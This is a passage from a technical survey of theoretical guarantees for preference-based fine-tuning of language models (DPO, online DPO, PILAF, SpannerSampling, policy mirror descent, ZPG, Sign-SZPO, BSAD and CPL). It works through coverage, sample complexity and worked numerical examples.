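The theorem of Kim and colleagues applies only when each batch is large enough, so it is consistent with the failure that Xie and colleagues proved. In the two-response example at β = 0.01, the better response has a probability of about 4 in a million. A batch of 1,000 pairs contains it less than 1% of the time, so online DPO usually learns nothing from a batch that size. A batch of a million pairs almost certainly contains it, and online DPO can then learn quickly.

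The threshold grows exponentially as β falls. The weights θ⋆ are the reward's weights divided by β, so halving β doubles the distance R that training may have to cover. Kim and colleagues give a case in which C is of order e^R. If the reward's weights have length 1, e^R is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Its online algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from π_ref and adds no exploration bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret over T rounds is at most of order e^(1/β) · log T, multiplied by a measure of the reward class's complexity. This unusually slow growth in T is possible because the optimal policy never changes a response's probability under π_ref by more than a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 at β = 1, but it is large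 when β is small, and the guarantee then weakens as much as the counterexample suggests it must.

Fresh feedback therefore keeps poor coverage from slowing learning repeatedly, but with passive sampling, poor coverage still delays finding the first good response.

### Which pairs should annotators compare?

Online training also lets engineers choose how to sample each pair of responses. The simplest option is to draw both from the current policy, but Feng and colleagues show that this distorts the DPO update. To improve the true objective, the correction for each pair should be proportional to the error in its reward gap, but the DPO gradient uses the error in the predicted preference probability instead. When one response is strongly preferred, the logistic curve is nearly flat, so a large reward error produces only a small correction.

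Their sampler, PILAF, compensates by showing annotators more of these pairs. Half the time it draws both responses from the current policy π_θ. Otherwise it draws one from each of

π⁺ ∝ π_θ · (π_θ/π_ref)^β and π⁻ ∝ π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ)^β.

The policy π⁺ exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and π⁻ partly reverses them. In the exact version of the method, the mixture samples each pair in proportion to π_θ(y₁|x) · π_θ(y₂|x) divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the pair's implicit reward gap. This cancels the distortion to a first approximation. The practical version mixes the two models' outputs at each token, which takes 50% more compute to generate each pair but needs no extra labels.

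To test this, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A reward model served as the annotator and also provided the final scores. The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, so higher (less negative) values are better.

| Sampler | Reward, iterative | KL, iterative | Objective, iterative | Reward, online | KL, online | Objective, online |
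|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| XPO-style | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

PILAF reached the best objective value in both settings, and in iterative training it matched the other samplers' final rewards with about 40% less training. The XPO-style method came second in iterative training and last in online training, so its stronger worst-case guarantee did not consistently lead to better results.

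PILAF does not solve the problem of responses that the policy never samples. At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so π⁺ and π⁻ equal it too, and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. In the two-response example, the policy would stay at π_ref for as long as it does under online DPO. PILAF's theory concerns how efficiently the policy learns from responses it already produces.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studies a similar sampler, assuming exact gradients. Drawing responses uniformly reduces the error by a constant factor at each step. Near the optimum, a sampler that uses the true reward squares the error at each step, roughly doubling the number of correct digits. Nobody has the true reward in practice, but a version based on the current policy is nearly as fast.

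### What happens after many rounds?

Coverage improves steadily in Kim and colleagues' theorem because the target stays fixed. Two common practices can change the target: using the latest policy as the next reference policy, and sampling from the latest policy with a loss such as IPO, whose target depends on which responses are compared. With Bradley–Terry annotators and a fixed reference policy, DPO's ideal target does not depend on the sampler.

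Replacing the reference policy each round has the same effect as lowering β. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref · exp(Kr/β), where π_ref is the original reference. In the three-response example at β = 1, C's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.14, 0.32 and 0.58 over four rounds. This lets training reach a rare response in stages but removes the limit on how far the policy can move. After ten rounds, C's probability is 0.998.

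*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses these practices together for IPO and reports similar behaviour for DPO. In the paper's model, m measures how closely the reference policy follows the current policy, from 0 (the reference stays fixed) to 1 (the current policy fully replaces it each round). A share s of the samples comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. Each update is exact, so there is no sampling noise.

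They prove that the policy converges to a single limit from any starting point if

m + s · ‖P − ½‖/(2β) < 1,

where P is the table of preference probabilities and the norm measures how far they are from even. A larger β, more data from a fixed source, or a more stable reference policy therefore all favour convergence.

When preferences form a cycle, the policy can chase whichever response beats its current favourite. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time with probability ½ + a. If the original reference policy and the fixed source are both uniform, the even split between the three responses is unstable whenever

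m² + a²s²/(3β²) > 1.

With 70% majorities and only on-policy data, a fixed reference policy leads to oscillation when β is below about 0.115. At m = 0.9, this threshold rises to about 0.265. If m = 1, any amount of on-policy sampling is enough.

With consistent preferences, the risk is instead that the policy collapses onto a single response. If people agree on a ranking and their preferences are stronger between responses further apart in it, fully replacing the reference policy (m = 1) drives the probability of the top response to 1. When m is below 1, the policy keeps some variety, but very little if s/(β(1 − m)) is large. A more diverse fixed reference policy does not prevent this, because repeated updates weaken its influence.

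Chen and colleagues tested the equations on preference tables built from human ratings of four responses per prompt. Of the tables they kept, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 had a consistent ranking. Oscillation became stronger and variety fell as m or s/β increased. They simulated the update rule and did not train a language model.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence from real training. They tested REBEL, which fits the policy to reward differences and uses the previous policy as its reference. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. When they subtracted part of the reward that the policy had already learned, the win rate rose in every round and reached 44.1%. The difference is only about one point, but its direction matches the prediction that repeatedly applying the same reward eventually pushes the policy too far.

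## How much computation does a weak initial policy cost?

Most guarantees bound the number of human comparisons, because comparisons are expensive. Training also takes computation, both to generate responses and to take gradient steps. A method can reduce the number of comparisons it needs by using more computation.

In the three-response example, estimating the reward gap between B and C to within 0.1 takes about 36,000 pairs from π_ref if annotators compare every pair. An engineer who chooses which pairs to label needs only about 500 comparisons of C with B, after about 100 draws from the model to find C. If C had a probability of one in a million, 500 comparisons would still be enough, but finding C would take about a million draws.

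Much of the theory on computation assumes that the learner receives a numerical reward for each response, as it would from a proof checker. Only some of these results carry over to learning from comparisons.

### A lower bound on sampling

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count calls to a sampling oracle separately from requests for rewards. The learner can access the model only through this oracle. In each call, it submits a prompt and receives one response with its features. It does not know the features of responses it has not drawn. A weak oracle samples only from π_ref, while a strong one samples from any policy the learner chooses in the class.

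The policies have the same form as in Kim and colleagues' analysis of online DPO, with weights on d features. Learning these weights resembles fine-tuning only the last layer of a network.

Let C be the maximum density ratio of the optimal policy π⋆ to π_ref. For rewards between 0 and 1 and Y possible responses, an algorithm that works on every such problem must either request at least Y/8 rewards or make at least order

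min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

sampling calls, even with the strong oracle. The last term does not matter once d is at least 1/β³, which is 1,000 at β = 0.1. The middle term is then about 150, and at β = 0.02 it is about 7 × 10¹⁰. Some exponential limit is unavoidable, because the formula for π⋆ never allows C to exceed e^(1/β).

In the proof, only one response is good, and the learner doesn't know which. The reference policy π_ref gives nearly all its probability to a worthless response and a small probability p to the good one, whose feature vector points in a random direction. Sampling from a policy with different weights raises the good response's odds by more than a factor of e only if those weights point close enough to that direction. In high dimensions, a guessed direction is almost never close enough. The learner can keep guessing directions, draw about 1/p responses from π_ref,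 or test the Y responses one by one. Once it finds the good response, a single reward is enough to identify it.

This bound also applies to learning from Bradley–Terry comparisons. A learner that sees exact rewards can simulate an annotator by choosing y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Any method that learns from comparisons can therefore run on rewards, using two per comparison, so the bound applies to it. This includes standard RLHF, because the bound does not depend on what the learner does with its samples.

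### SpannerSampling: many draws, few labels

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose sampling cost grows in proportion to C while its label count does not depend on C at all. It works in two phases:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from π_ref, and request rewards only for a pair whose feature difference is unlike those already labelled. In d dimensions only a limited number of pairs can be new in this sense, so generating more pairs does not keep adding labels.
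2. Fit a reward to the labelled data, sample from a policy that favours high fitted reward, label the new responses and repeat. Wherever the first phase left a reward gap uncertain, treat that gap as zero.

The second phase uses rejection sampling, drawing responses from π_ref and keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the fitted reward gap between that response and another from π_ref. Treating uncertain gaps as zero limits sampling to about C draws per accepted response. Otherwise, a wrong estimate could favour responses much rarer than any that π⋆ favours.

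For ε below β, SpannerSampling needs on the order of R_max²d²/(βε) labels, ignoring logarithms. The number of sampling calls is of order C · (R_max/β)² times the square of the number of labels. With d = 100 features, R_max = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 10 million labels and C × 10¹⁶ sampling calls. SpannerSampling matches the lower bound in its dependence on C, but the other factors make it impractical. Its final policy is also a sampling procedure rather than a fine-tuned model, so every response requires about C draws from π_ref.

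With comparison feedback, only the fitting step changes, from least squares to a DPO-like logistic loss, and the number of labels grows by a factor of e^(R_max).

A second algorithm can require much less computation if the optimal policy has the same linear form at every token, which linear rewards for whole responses do not guarantee. This algorithm explores token by token, and the computation it needs depends on the largest density ratio for a single token. If that ratio is 2, the ratio for a whole 53-token summary can be as high as 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵.

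### Why changing the DPO loss is not enough

SpannerSampling generates responses first and then decides which to label, whereas XPO and online DPO label every response their policies produce. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm *proper* if every response it labels comes directly from a policy in its class. Any method that picks its next policy by minimising a loss over the class, and then samples from that policy, is proper.

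They prove that no proper algorithm can solve every problem of this kind with a label count polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ and a running time polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ. This also rules out a running time polynomial in d, C, 1/ε and 1/δ, because C never exceeds e^(1/β). The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness.

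The proof builds such a logic problem into the features. The task is to choose values for a set of variables that satisfy as many clauses as possible, where each clause requires k variables to take particular values. Each response stands for a clause, and a policy's weights stand for a choice of values. Unless the weights satisfy a large share of the clauses, the policy almost always gives the same uninformative response, so the learner would have to nearly solve the logic problem before it received any useful information. Comparisons do not help, because when the uninformative response is compared with itself, each copy is equally likely to be preferred.

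| Method | Labels in the worst case | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least order min(C, e^(R_max/β)) | Two samples per round; each update is easy |
| XPO | About d²/ε², whatever C is | Two samples per round; finding the next policy can be intractable |
| SpannerSampling | About d²/(βε), whatever C is | Sampling grows in proportion to C |

XPO needs few labels even when coverage is poor, but the theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can minimize its loss in general, even for linear softmax policies. Xie and colleagues had left open whether such an algorithm exists. Using a different exploratory term in the DPO loss would have the same limitation.

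The theorem concerns features chosen to be difficult, so XPO-style training may still work well on real language models. But it suggests using computation differently, by generating many more responses than annotators will see and choosing pairs by how informative their labels would be.

### How reinforcement learning can lose good coverage

With an explicit reward, a policy still has to find good responses. Even one that finds them easily at first can stop doing so during training, according to Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure coverage by the average number of draws needed to see a best response, which is 100 for π_ref in the three-response example.

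Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, which takes gradient steps to increase the average reward. For any ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt and a coefficient of at most 6, so the initial policy gives a best response at least one time in six. During training, the coefficient nevertheless rises to

exp(Θ(1/√ε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward, and stay there, is at least of the same order. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value roughly squares this number. The result holds with exact gradients and a separate score for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses is to blame.

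The best response can lose probability even while the average reward rises. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, and a second response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2. Many responses with zero reward share the remaining third. REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward, which is 0.62. The second response's score rises by 0.142 per unit of learning rate, while the best response's rises by only 0.064. The second response therefore gains probability, and part of that gain comes from the best response.

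As the best response becomes rarer, its gradient shrinks and learning stalls. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it never changes the policy. If the policy produces the best response with probability 1/6, 17 draws include it more than 95% of the time.

A KL penalty towards the initial policy does not prevent the collapse. The policy can end within ε of the best reward only if the penalty coefficient β is of order ε or smaller. A penalty this weak pulls the policy back only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

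Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO with a fixed reference policy is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum. That reason is incomplete, since two methods can reach the same optimum through different updates. However, if each response has its own score and training takes one gradient step per fresh batch, the expected update of a squared-loss version of online DPO with numerical rewards is proportional to REINFORCE's. With Bradley–Terry comparisons, the updates are similar while reward gaps are small, because the logistic curve is then nearly straight. The theorem does not cover versions that fully minimise the loss before sampling again, because they update the policy differently.

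### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to replace the reference policy regularly with the latest policy. Their general method, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), repeats two steps:

1. Set the reference policy to the current policy π_t.
2. Train the next policy to approximate π_t · exp(r/β)/Z, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with that reference.

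Each round has to improve the policy only slightly, so β can be large. In one of the algorithms analysed, this keeps the policy's probability for any response at least about 1/55 of its target throughout a round, so the gradient stays useful. If every round were exact, the average reward after T rounds would be within (β log C)/T of the best possible, where C is now the initial policy's average number of draws. The average reward and the probability of a best response would both rise in every round.

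Real rounds are inexact, and their errors accumulate. The theorem therefore requires the KL divergence of each new policy from its target to be at most

1/(64 C T² log(eT)).

The final gap is then at most β log(2C)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives best responses at least half as often as the initial policy did. With C = 6, β = 1 and a target gap of 0.05, the method needs T = 50 rounds, each accurate to a KL divergence of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The guarantee about best responses covers at least 77% of prompts. These requirements are strict, but they grow polynomially, while the computation REINFORCE needs grows exponentially.

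Huang and colleagues prove polynomial bounds for five algorithms. For four of them, the bounds cover both samples and gradient steps, assuming softmax policies with fixed features and rewards linear in those features. The table shows how the bounds grow as ε shrinks.

| Algorithm | How it trains in each round | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Maximises reward minus a KL penalty, without PPO's clipping | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
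| KimiPO | Fits log-ratios to reward minus average reward | 1/ε^3.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
| KimiPO-Norm | Replaces the average with an estimate of β log Z | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | Adds clipping to PPO-NoClip | No general bound | 1/ε³ |

The sample bound for PPO-Lite holds for general policy classes that contain each round's target, provided training solves each round accurately. KimiPO is a simplified version of the method used to train the Kimi models. Rebel-OnPolicy is the closest to DPO because it also cancels the unknown β log Z by comparing two responses.

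All five guarantees assume numerical rewards, so none directly covers DPO's logistic loss on human comparisons. A reward model fitted to comparisons could supply the rewards, but training would then converge to the policy that scores highest under that model, even where the model is wrong. This matters more with resets, because repeated resets remove the limit on how far the policy can move from responses that the reward model scores reliably.

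Resets also do not add coverage that the initial policy lacked. All five algorithms still need more computation as C grows, so finding a best response that the initial policy produces with a probability of one in a million takes a lot of computation.

### Accurate rewards that are slow to learn from

The reward function also affects training speed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on training time that depends on V, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses from the initial policy. Policy-gradient training takes time of at least order V^(−1/3) to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether that reward is the reward model's score or the true reward. When V is small, the gradient and its rate of change are both small, so training cannot speed up quickly.

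The proof covers any network that produces tokens through a softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The theorem applies to standard RLHF with a reward model fitted to comparisons, because it does not depend on where the scores came from, but it does not apply to DPO on a fixed dataset.

Accuracy in the usual sense does not prevent low variance, since it depends only on the order of the scores. Consider two reward models for the three-response example:

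| | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance under π_ref | Initial rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0, 0.01, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.04 | 0.0026 |
| Model 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.95 | 0.225 |

The last column gives the rise in true reward per unit of time at the start of training, without a KL penalty. True reward initially rises 87 times faster with the less accurate model, because that model gives clearly different scores to A and B, the two responses the policy usually produces. The more accurate model scores A and B almost equally and gives a high score only to C, which the policy rarely produces. The more accurate model does better later in training because it eventually leads the policy to C, while the other model leads it to B.

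Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result for policies with a separate score for each response. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily more slowly in training than an almost completely inaccurate one does. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since scores that separate one policy's usual responses may barely separate another's. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward with higher variance sometimes led to better performance than training on the true reward.

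Low variance is also one way a weak initial policy slows training. If responses are either right or wrong and the policy is right with a small probability p, the variance is about p. The theorem's minimum training time then grows like p^(−1/3), so reducing p from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million multiplies that minimum by 100. Training may take much longer than the minimum.

### Matching the best of several draws

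Best-of-K sampling gives another way to express what the initial policy makes possible. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, train a policy so that a single response does about as well as the best of K responses from the policy that generated the data. Their method, GGPO, starts from the same formula as DPO. At the optimum, the adjusted reward

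R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

equals β log Z(x) for every response to a prompt. GGPO compares the adjusted rewards R₁, …, R_m of a whole group by minimising

β log(average of e^(R_i/β)) − average of R_i.

This loss is zero only when all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal. With β = 1 and a group containing A, B and C once each, the loss is 0.31 at the start of training and zero at π⋆.

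The average loss over very large groups also bounds the policy's suboptimality. If the current policy generated the responses, the loss equals the suboptimality. If another policy generated them, the suboptimality is at most the loss times the largest density ratio of the current policy to that other policy. Coverage therefore matters here too, although training doesn't require calculating the ratio.

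GGPO also refreshes its reference policy periodically. For right-or-wrong rewards, Zhang and Zhang prove that the final policy's average reward can approach that of best-of-K sampling from the initial policy. Their bound subtracts terms for inexact fitting and for token-by-token mismatch between the policy that generates responses and the one in training, and it holds only if the policy stays close to its current reference. If the initial policy is right one time in a million, best-of-100 is right only 0.01% of the time, so a policy that matched it would still almost always be wrong.

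GGPO's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.6 with a refreshed reference policy and 33.0 with a fixed one. Refreshes may have helped by preserving coverage, but they also weaken the overall regularisation, which could account for part of the gain.

The guarantee does not transfer directly to human comparisons, because the loss needs a numerical reward for every response. GGPO also trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong responses. With groups of eight, about 8% of groups are usable if the model is right 1% of the time, but only about one in 125,000 is usable if the model is right one time in a million.

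## What can be guaranteed in multi-step tasks or when the preference model is unknown?

DPO's guarantees assume that a prompt and its response form a single decision and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. An agent that books flights or steers a robot makes a sequence of decisions whose results can depend on chance. DPO's loss can then lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Some direct methods avoid this problem, but the ones that work with general policy networks guarantee only that training reaches a stationary point, which may be a poor policy.

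### Why random consequences break DPO

In a multi-step task, annotators compare *trajectories*, which record the agent's actions and their outcomes. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each outcome. The environment's factors cancel in the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under π_θ and π_ref, so the DPO loss is still easy to calculate. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) shows why this can be the wrong loss to use.

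Let s_h be the situation at step h, a_h the action taken there, and V(s_h) the highest value of the KL-regularised objective attainable from that point. At every step before the last, the optimal policy satisfies

β log(π⋆(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h)) = E[V(s_(h+1))] − V(s_h).

At the last step, the reward replaces E[V(s_(h+1))]. Adding up all the steps gives the reward of a trajectory τ:

r(τ) = β Σ log(π⋆(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h)) + V(s₁) + Σ [V(s_(h+1)) − E[V(s_(h+1))]].

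V(s₁) cancels when both trajectories start from the same prompt. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better each outcome was than the average outcome of the same action. This sum does not cancel, but the DPO loss leaves it out. Calculating it would require a model of the environment and of the value of each outcome.

For example, an agent chooses between Safe, which always earns a reward of 1, and Risky, which earns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Risky has the higher mean reward, 2, but it usually fails, so Bradley–Terry annotators who see the outcomes choose the Risky trajectory over the Safe one only 42% of the time. If the reference policy chooses each action half the time and β is 0.25, DPO lowers the probability of Risky to 0.20, which reduces the average reward from 1.5 to 1.2. The optimal policy chooses Risky with probability 0.98. Standard RLHF avoids this mistake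 if its reward model scores the outcomes correctly, because the reinforcement learning stage averages over them.

*From r to Q* (2024) treats each token in ordinary text generation as an action whose only effect is to extend the text, so the luck term is zero and DPO's derivation holds. The derivation also holds for a mathematics agent that runs code, provided the code's output depends only on what the agent has written. The loss should then include only the agent's own tokens, though some earlier work also included the tool's output.

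Nika and colleagues also assume deterministic transitions when they extend DPO to multi-step tasks. Their loss replaces the policy's probabilities with how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. XPO's multi-step guarantee has the same restriction. None of these results covers an agent that talks to customers or searches a changing website.

### ZPG: testing small changes to the policy

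Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, avoid any formula for the optimal policy. Their method, ZPG, makes a small random change to the policy and asks annotators whether the resulting behaviour is better. It needs to know the *link function*, which converts a difference in reward into a preference probability. Under Bradley–Terry, this is the logistic function σ. Each update has five steps:

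1. Draw a random direction v in the space of the policy's d weights, and create a second policy with weights θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run both policies to produce N pairs of trajectories, with one trajectory from each policy in every pair.
3. Ask M annotators to compare each pair, and record the share p who prefer the changed policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each p into a reward difference with the inverse link function, which is log(p/(1 − p)) under Bradley–Terry, and average the results over the N pairs. This estimates the difference in value, or average reward, between the two policies.
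5. Move θ along v by an amount proportional to this difference times d/μ. A negative difference moves it the opposite way.

The conversion has to happen separately for each pair. If one policy chooses Safe and the other Risky, nearly all annotators prefer a successful Risky trajectory to Safe, which implies a difference of 9, and about 27% prefer a failed one, which implies −1. The average is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, the true difference in value. Averaging the preferences first would give 42% and wrongly favour Safe. But only about one annotator in 8,000 would prefer Safe to a successful Risky trajectory, so measuring that preference reliably takes many thousands of answers.

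After T updates, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen update is at most of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^1.5/√N,

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and rewards lie between 0 and H. The three terms come from the limited number of updates, annotators per pair and trajectories. The distance μ cannot be too small, because the factor d/μ also multiplies errors in the estimated value difference.

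To bring the squared gradient below ε, ZPG needs on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, up to a logarithmic factor. This is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but with d = 100 weights, H = 20 steps and ε = 0.1 it comes to about 10²⁵ answers, far too many for a practical guarantee. The bound also treats the steepness of the inverse link as a constant, although under Bradley–Terry it grows like e^H.

A block-coordinate version, ZBCPG, changes only a few randomly chosen weights at a time. It has the same bound and lets several agents test different blocks of weights in parallel.

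Zhang and Ying tested ZPG and ZBCPG on a 5 × 5 grid where each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. The policy had 100 weights, and each method could use about a billion simulated answers. The final average rewards were 1.94 for ZPG, 1.91 for ZBCPG, 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for DPO, each with a margin of about 0.09.

DPO's very low score is weak evidence about the effect of random transitions. Online DPO used the same incorrect loss and nearly the same implementation, and both methods used fresh comparisons, but online DPO updated its reference policy while DPO kept its reference fixed. Online DPO finished only slightly behind the other methods, so most of DPO's deficit probably comes from staying close to a poor starting policy.

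### Sign-SZPO: learning without a known link

Nobody knows the exact link function for human annotators. Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, drop this requirement by estimating only which of two policies is better, and not by how much. Their algorithm also adds a random vector μv to the weights, but the rest of the update is different:

1. Sample N pairs of batches, with D trajectories from the current policy in one batch and D from the changed policy in the other.
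2. Ask which batch in each pair has the higher average reward.
3. Take a majority vote over the N answers. Move along v if the changed policy wins, and along −v otherwise.

The theory still assumes that the link is smooth and symmetric, and that annotators are more likely to choose a batch as its reward advantage grows. With a suitable μ, the expected length of the gradient is at most of order

√d · [√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D],

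up to logarithmic factors. The first term again comes from the limited number of updates. The second is the chance of error in the majority vote, which is smaller when annotators are sensitive to small differences, as measured by the link's slope at zero, σ′(0). For Bradley–Terry this slope is 1/4.

The third term arises because annotators may, on average, favour the worse of two policies whose values differ by less than ε_D. In that case, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain. In the Safe–Risky example, annotators comparing single trajectories favour Safe on average, though Risky's value is higher by 1. Larger batches help because their average rewards are closer to the policies' true values. With ten trajectories per batch, annotators favour Risky 68% of the time.

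Zhang and Ying prove that ε_D is at most of order H/√D, so the third term shrinks only like D^(−1/4). For 100 weights, 20 steps and the same accuracy as in the ZPG calculation, D would have to be about 400 million, ignoring constants, which is too large a batch for any annotator to judge. ε_D also depends on the link. It is zero if the link is linear over the whole reward range, because the average preference then depends only on the average reward difference. A link close to a step function makes votes on clear differences more reliable but can make ε_D larger.

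To test what happens when the assumed link is wrong, they trained policies with about 6,000 weights to control two simulated robots. Each update used one pair of trajectories and 101 simulated annotators. Online DPO, PPO and ZPG always assumed a logistic link, while the annotators followed either a logistic or a linear one. The table shows the average final reward over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
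|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the wrong link, ZPG lost 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. ZPG still did well because a wrong link distorts the size of its steps more than their direction. These robots move almost deterministically, so the experiment doesn't test the hardest cases for single comparisons. In a separate grid test with random moves and a linear link, ZPG reached a final reward similar to Sign-SZPO's but took longer.

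### How the starting policy affects a stationary-point guarantee

Neither bound contains a coverage coefficient. This does not mean that the starting policy is unimportant, because both theorems guarantee only a small gradient.

The proofs use the starting policy's value. In ZPG's proof, each update raises the policy's value in proportion to the squared gradient, apart from estimation errors. The total rise cannot exceed the gap in value between the starting policy and the best one, so the gradient cannot stay large for long. The published bound replaces this gap with H, the largest possible gap. If H is 20 and the starting policy is only 2 below the best, the first term of the bound falls to the same size in a tenth as many updates. The numbers of annotators and trajectories needed per update stay the same.

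The starting policy also affects where the search ends. Both methods move uphill in small steps, so they can stop at a local peak near the start or on a plateau. Suppose a policy has two possible responses with separate scores, a right one with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0. If the policy gives the right response with probability p, its squared gradient is 2p²(1 − p)². At p = 0.01 this is about 0.0002, so an algorithm that returned this policy unchanged would satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.001, although the policy is wrong 99% of the time.

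An extra condition can turn a small gradient into a guarantee of near-optimal performance. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a constant c such that, for every policy,

V(best policy) − V(π_θ) ≤ c · (squared gradient at θ).

Here V(π) is the policy's average reward. Every stationary point is then a global optimum. The same holds if V(π) is a concave function of the weights. Zhang and Ying doubt that such conditions hold in practice, but they conjecture that Sign-SZPO converges globally when every situation and action has its own score.

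In the two-response example, c must be at least 1/(2p²(1 − p)), where p is the lowest probability of the right response among the policies considered. This is about 5,000 at p = 0.01 and 5 × 10¹¹ at p = 10⁻⁶. Under this condition, the guarantee therefore still depends on coverage, through the size of c.

The experiments say little about weak starting policies. On the robot tasks, every method began with a policy trained to imitate 30 expert trajectories.

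### BSAD: finding the optimal policy in a small world

If the numbers of possible situations and actions are finite and small, a direct method can find the best policy from any start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents one such method, BSAD, which works backwards from the last step. In each situation at that step, it compares actions until one beats every alternative with high confidence. It then fixes those choices and moves to the step before. A separate exploration rule steers the agent towards situations it has rarely visited.

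The method asks annotators which of two batches of b trajectories has the higher average reward, and the theory assumes that they always answer correctly. A larger b ensures that the best action usually wins, as in the Safe–Risky example. With probability at least 1 − δ, BSAD returns the exact optimal policy after a number of trajectories of order

S · A³ · H³ · b · log(1/δ) / (g²p²),

up to other logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and g is the smallest margin above 50% by which the best action wins. For each situation, take the highest probability with which any policy can reach it; p is the lowest of these values.

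This bound is *instance-dependent*, so it is smaller for problems with clear differences between actions. It also requires a single deterministic policy that is best in every situation. The bound does not depend on the initial policy, because BSAD explores every situation. It depends instead on whether any policy can reach a situation, much as XPO's guarantee depends on coverability rather than coverage by the initial policy.

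In a two-step simulation, BSAD found the best policy with larger batches but settled on a worse one with batches of two or four trajectories. A language model can write any text, so p would be 1, but there are too many situations to use the method. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.

### When annotators judge decisions instead of outcomes

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) keep a simple DPO-like loss in multi-step tasks by assuming that annotators' preferences reflect *regret* rather than total reward. Regret measures how far each action falls short of the best action available at the time. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. Two clips that both end before the goal have the same total reward, even if the robot approaches the goal in one and moves away in the other. The first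 clip has lower regret, which explains why people would prefer it.

With an added bonus for randomness in the policy, an action's regret equals −α log π⋆(a|s), where α sets the size of the bonus. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) therefore minimises

−log σ(α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁻|s_t⁻)),

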